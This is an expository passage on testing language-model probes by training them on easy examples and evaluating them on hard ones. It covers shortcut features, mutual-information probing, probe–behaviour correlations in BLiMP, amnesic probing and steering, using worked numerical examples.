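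Neither gap measure would reveal this error. Mallen and colleagues use AUROC, which ignores the threshold. Hase and colleagues' probe compares answer options for the same question, and since the options all share the same difficulty, the shift cancels out. Anyone who wants to use a probe with a fixed threshold should therefore also report its accuracy on hard questions.

The example also suggests that human ratings test more clearly whether a probe can handle unfamiliar vectors, since models represent human difficulty more distinctly. Human ratings also fit the practical reason for training on easy examples, which is that people have trouble labelling questions they find hard. But the model may easily answer a question that people find hard, in which case success on it is less impressive.

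Model-based difficulty scores have the opposite problem. They select questions that models get wrong, and if a model does not know an answer, it may contain nothing for a probe to detect. Interpreting a low probe score therefore requires a control probe trained on questions of every difficulty. The choice of rating model also matters. Hase and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters to rate questions for one with 70 billion. For three of their sets, Mallen and colleagues used the loss of Pythia models, including sizes that they also tested, which reintroduces some of the circularity of Kunz and Kuhlmann's example-loss score.

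A hardness score should not reveal the label, whatever its source. City size did so in the population questions. Hase and colleagues could not use answer length as a hardness score for StrategyQA because every answer is "yes" or "no", so a split by length would have separated all the "no" answers from all the "yes" answers.

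## What success and failure show about the representation

A probe can score low on hard examples even when the vectors contain the feature. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that there are infinitely many ways to approximate the same labels, so the probe may have relied on something else. Extending the earlier example of a linear probe misled by a shortcut shows that a small change can reverse the result.

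### When the probe prefers the shortcut

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of each vector encodes the shortcut and the second encodes the true feature. With a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the easy training points are $(2y, y)$ and the hard test points are $(-2y, y)$.

A maximum-margin linear probe places its boundary as far as possible from the training points. It does this by finding the shortest weight vector $w$ with $w \cdot (2, 1) \ge 1$, which is $w = (2/5, 1/5)$. A hard point gets the score $-\frac{3}{5}y$, so the probe misclassifies every hard point, although the second coordinate alone would classify them all correctly. The probe gives the shortcut more weight because this widens the margin. The training points are about 2.24 from its boundary, compared with 2 if it used only the shortcut and 1 if it used only the true feature.

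If the scales are swapped, so that the training points are $y(1, 2)$ and the hard points are $(-y, 2y)$, the weights become $(1/5, 2/5)$. The hard points then get the score $\frac{3}{5}y$, and the probe classifies them all correctly. In general, if the training points are $y(s, t)$ and the hard points are $(-sy, ty)$, the score is proportional to $y(t^2 - s^2)$, so the probe succeeds only if the true feature has the larger scale. A common step before training is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This turns the training points in both versions into $y(1, 1)$, and all the hard points then fall on the boundary.

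The same information thus gives 0% accuracy, 100% accuracy or a tie, depending only on scale. An extrapolation test measures both what the vectors contain and which feature the probe relies on.

The control setup helps to separate the two. If the training data include both $y(2, 1)$ and $(-2y, y)$, the shortest weight vector that classifies them all with the required margin is $(0, 1)$, which ignores the shortcut. In this noise-free example, a single hard training point is enough. If the control score is high and the extrapolation score is low, the vectors contain something that predicts the labels of hard examples, though it may be another shortcut.

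If researchers know which direction carries the shortcut, they can also delete that direction from the vectors and train on the easy examples again. Here that leaves $y(0, 1)$, and the new probe passes. Deleting the direction that the first probe learned would not work, because all the easy points lie along it and nothing would remain to train on.

A preference for shortcuts isn't the only possible cause of failure, since a change in the mix of labels can also lower the score.

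### When a shortcut still works

A probe can also pass the test without using a feature that generalises. If the shortcut and the label conflict in only 10% of the hard examples, a probe that uses only the shortcut scores 90%.

To check whether a probe relies on a shortcut, researchers can train a classifier that receives only the suspected shortcut, such as the neighbouring words, and test it on the hard set. They can then report the probe's accuracy on the hard examples that this classifier gets wrong. With two labels, a probe that follows the shortcut also gets all of these wrong, so it scores 0% on them even if it scored 90% on the full hard set. This check works only for shortcuts that researchers have thought of.

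### When the hard set is barely harder

A probe can also pass because the split is lenient. Comparing control with standard accuracy is not enough to tell whether a split is lenient. A harder test set should lower accuracy even after training on everything, but test examples can also be very unlike the training examples without being harder in themselves. On the speed-of-learning split, the control did about as well as the standard setup, but the accuracy of probes trained on the easy set collapsed.

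A better check is to run the same split on vectors where the probe should fail. For a property that depends on context, these could be the vectors from BERT's layer 0. If a probe on layer 0 also passes, the split is too lenient to provide evidence about the higher layers.

### When the probe computes the property itself

A flexible probe may combine simpler features into a property that the vectors do not encode as such. Suppose a vector records whether the subject of a sentence is plural ($s = 1$) or singular ($s = 0$), and does the same for the verb with $v$. It has no separate feature for whether the two agree. A probe with two ReLU units can compute one:

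$$\text{disagreement} = \text{ReLU}(s - v) + \text{ReLU}(v - s).$$

The sum is 0 if the numbers match and 1 if they differ. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probe has 64 such units. If BERT encodes the subject's number $s$ and the verb's number $v$ the same way in long sentences as in short ones, a probe trained on short sentences will classify agreement correctly in long ones. Its success shows that the encoding of $s$ and $v$ is stable, but not that BERT has combined them.

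Training a linear probe on the same split tests whether the vectors contain the property or only its ingredients, $s$ and $v$, because a linear probe can get at most three of their four combinations right from the ingredients alone. If only the nonlinear probe passes, researchers can claim that the vectors contain stable ingredients, but not that they contain the property. If a probe trained on a randomised network's vectors extrapolates equally well, the model's training probably contributed little.

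Making a probe more flexible may hurt more often than it helps. Srey and colleagues' nonlinear probes generally did worse than linear ones on new datasets, perhaps because they had picked up patterns specific to the training dataset. Even on familiar data, they improved on linear probes mainly when the input was weak, such as a single summary number, and added little for hidden states. The new datasets were different rather than harder, but the result suggests that testing on unfamiliar data partly guards against an overly flexible probe, even without a limit on its size.

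Kunz and Kuhlmann used one architecture throughout, so their results do not show how capacity affects extrapolation from easy examples. Using only linear probes would risk missing properties that are present in the representation. As Kunz notes in her dissertation, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez argued in 2019 that there is no reason to expect a model's intermediate layers to make every property linearly separable.

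### False positives and false negatives

A probe can pass the test although the vectors contain no generalisable feature (a false positive), or fail it although they contain one (a false negative). Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that probing research should worry more about false positives, at least for now. Classifiers can learn many tasks even from random word vectors, so ordinary tests tend to overestimate what a representation contains. A harder test may reduce this error but miss some real features.

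Invented numbers show what this exchange involves. Suppose researchers test 100 representations, of which 50 contain the feature:

| | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| passes among the 50 with the feature | 48 | 30 |
| passes among the 50 without it | 40 | 5 |
| share of passes that have the feature | 55% | 86% |
| share of failures that have the feature | 17% | 31% |

A harder test makes success stronger evidence that the feature is present, but makes failure weaker evidence that it is absent. Whether this is an improvement depends on the claim. A researcher claiming that BERT has learned grammar should mainly avoid false positives. A company claiming that its vectors no longer reveal a writer's gender should mainly avoid false negatives, so a probe's failure on hard examples would be poor support for that claim.

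### The case for the strongest probe

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues care most about missed information. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a vector $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, but a probe $q$ provides an upper limit through its average loss, the cross-entropy:

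$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big].$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. A better probe, however complex, therefore always gives a better estimate. On this view, there is "no difference" between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising words. The same objection applies to the most-frequent-tag split, because English speakers know that some words are usually verbs.

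Their experiments show unusually clearly that a probe can miss information. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in 11 languages. For each estimate they trained 50 probes of various sizes and kept the best. Under the mild assumption that BERT never produces the same vector twice, each BERT vector identifies its word, so it must contain at least as much information about the word's tag as the fastText vector does. Yet in six languages the probe found less in BERT, although the difference for Telugu was almost zero. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so the probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.13 bits, apart from sampling error.

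BERT did better in dependency labelling, where context matters more. In English, the labels had 4.48 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.45 remained with BERT and 1.00 with fastText. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the total, the largest share in any of the languages.

If the best of 50 probes can miss information on ordinary test data, a probe trained only on easy examples will probably miss more. The cross-entropy equation makes the consequence precise. The control and extrapolation probes are tested on the same hard examples, so $H(T \mid R)$ is the same for both and cancels out of the difference:

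$$H_{\text{extrapolation}} - H_{\text{control}} = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}_{\text{extrapolation}}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}_{\text{control}}].$$

Measured in this way, the gap compares the errors of two probes. However wide it is, it can't show that the vectors lack information.

Mutual information also has a drawback. If BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, its vectors for a sentence determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT. They recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information, but do not define ease of extraction.

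An extrapolation test is one way to make that idea concrete. It checks whether easy examples are enough to find a rule that also works on hard ones. In the two-feature example, rescaling a coordinate leaves mutual information unchanged but can reverse the test result. The test therefore detects something about how the vectors are arranged that mutual information misses, but its result may also depend on a choice as minor as whether to standardise the data.

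Kunz describes a compromise from another 2020 paper by Pimentel and colleagues. It keeps a probe only if no other probe in the family is both simpler and more accurate. Researchers could apply the same rule to extrapolation accuracy.

### Features that do not predict behaviour

Even if a probe finds a feature that generalises, the model may not use it. Kunz cites 2021 work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who found that a network can encode linguistic properties irrelevant to the task it was trained on.

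Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for a connection between probes and behaviour in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to reconstruct the dependency arcs of sentences. To measure behaviour, they used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In one pair, a sentence about "the guests who conceal every waiter" ends with either "donate" or "donates". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

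None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted how often a model chose the grammatical sentence overall. Scores on two of the probes did correlate with accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. But a control probe trained on the similarity of word meanings gave a similar fit, so syntax may not explain the correlation.

For some especially difficult pairs, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the one arc that mattered, such as the arc between "guests" and "donate". Across models, the probe's success matched the model's own in only 40% to 60% of cases. Such a rate may mean that the two are unrelated. If the probe finds the arc 70% of the time and the model is right 70% of the time, independent results would match in

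$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of cases.

Poor transfer does not seem to explain this. The probes were trained on human-written sentences but reconstructed arcs about as well in BLiMP's template-generated ones. However, the models' overall accuracies ranged only from roughly 78% to 86%, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them uses the arcs its probe finds; testing that requires changing the vectors.

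### Amnesic probing

Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called amnesic probing. It deletes a property from a model's vectors and measures how much worse the model then performs. The deletion relies on an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction $w$ that it uses from every vector $x$:

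$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.
4. Let the model continue from the altered vectors, and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

According to Kunz, deleting low-level syntactic information harmed the predictions most. Deleting information about named entities had a small effect, and deleting information about phrase boundaries had none, even though probes easily learn to detect both. High probing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the information.

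A later variant, mnestic probing, instead keeps only the directions linked to the property and deletes the rest. Julia Rozanova and colleagues found this more informative on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, which has few labels and uses vectors of many dimensions.

Deleting any directions may harm a model, so researchers should delete the same number of random directions and compare the damage. They should also check that the property is gone. In the agreement example, a linear classifier finds no direction for agreement when all four combinations are equally common, so linear deletion removes nothing and a nonlinear probe can still read agreement perfectly. Pimentel and colleagues' advice is most useful here, because only a strong probe can support the claim that a property is absent. Deletion may also have no effect because the model has a copy of the information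 elsewhere, or because later layers work it out again from other words.

### Interventions on easy and hard examples

Which examples the researcher uses to find a direction also matters. Return to the two-feature example with training points $y(2, 1)$, and imagine two models. One decides by the sign of the first coordinate, the shortcut, and the other by the sign of the second, the true feature. Deleting the direction $(2, 1)$, which the probe learned from easy examples, reduces every easy point to zero, so both models lose their answers on easy inputs. A hard point becomes $(-0.8y,\ 1.6y)$. Both coordinates keep their signs, so neither model changes its answers on hard inputs. The direction $(0, 1)$, which a probe learns from easy and hard examples together, does distinguish the models:

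| Deleted direction | Model that uses the shortcut | Model that uses the true feature |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), learned from easy examples | loses its answers on easy inputs only | loses its answers on easy inputs only |
| (0, 1), learned from easy and hard examples | no change | loses its answers on all inputs |

An intervention along a probe's direction has the same weakness as the probe. If the direction mixes a shortcut with the true feature, a change in behaviour does not show which one the model uses. An extrapolation test should therefore come before the intervention. If a probe trained on easy examples fails on hard ones, its direction is a poor choice for an intervention, and the control probe's direction is likely to be better.

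Researchers can also steer a model by moving a vector along a direction, rather than deleting the direction, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, difference-in-means probes gave the best directions for steering and also transferred best from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones. The experiments compared only three kinds of probe, so this is weak evidence that the features a model uses are also the ones that generalise.

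*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) offers a reason why linear readability and use might go together. It argues that when a model has limited room, training it to predict the next word preserves the combinations of features that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, a direction's importance is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. The directions the theory picks out were the easiest for linear probes to read in artificial settings, trained transformers and pretrained language models. They were also the most effective for steering, but the evidence for this comes only from the controlled settings.

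That result need not conflict with Agarwal and colleagues', because one study ranks directions by how readable and how effective they are, while the other ranks whole models by their probe scores. The theory also implies a risk for tests on hard examples, since a linear probe might have trouble finding a feature needed only in rare, difficult sentences. Such a feature would score low on commonness even if it were essential there.

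Researchers could combine probing with steering by training a probe on easy examples, checking that it still predicts the label correctly on hard ones, and then steering the model along the probe's direction on both. If steering changes the model's answers as expected only on easy examples, the probe may have found a feature that the model uses only on easy ones.

### Outcomes and further checks

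| Outcome | What researchers may conclude | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation matches a high control score, and the known shortcuts fail on the hard set | The probe relies on information that stays stable under this change | Compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one, then intervene to test whether the model uses the information |
| Extrapolation matches a high control score, but a shortcut or layer 0 does as well | Nothing about a generalisable feature | Choose hard examples in which the shortcut and the label conflict |
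| Only a nonlinear probe extrapolates | The vectors contain stable ingredients for the property | Run a control task, and test a randomised network on the same split |
| Control is high and extrapolation low | The vectors contain information that predicts the hard labels, but this probe did not learn to use it from easy examples | Match the label frequencies, delete known shortcuts, or add a few hard examples to the training data |
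| Control and extrapolation are both low | The hard set is difficult for this probe, and the cause is unknown | Check the labels and try a stronger probe |
| Deleting the probe's direction harms the model more than deleting random directions | The model uses something that lies along this direction | Repeat the deletion on hard examples, with a direction learned from the full data |
| Deleting the probe's direction has no effect | There is no evidence that the model uses the feature | Look for leftover information with a nonlinear probe, and probe later layers |
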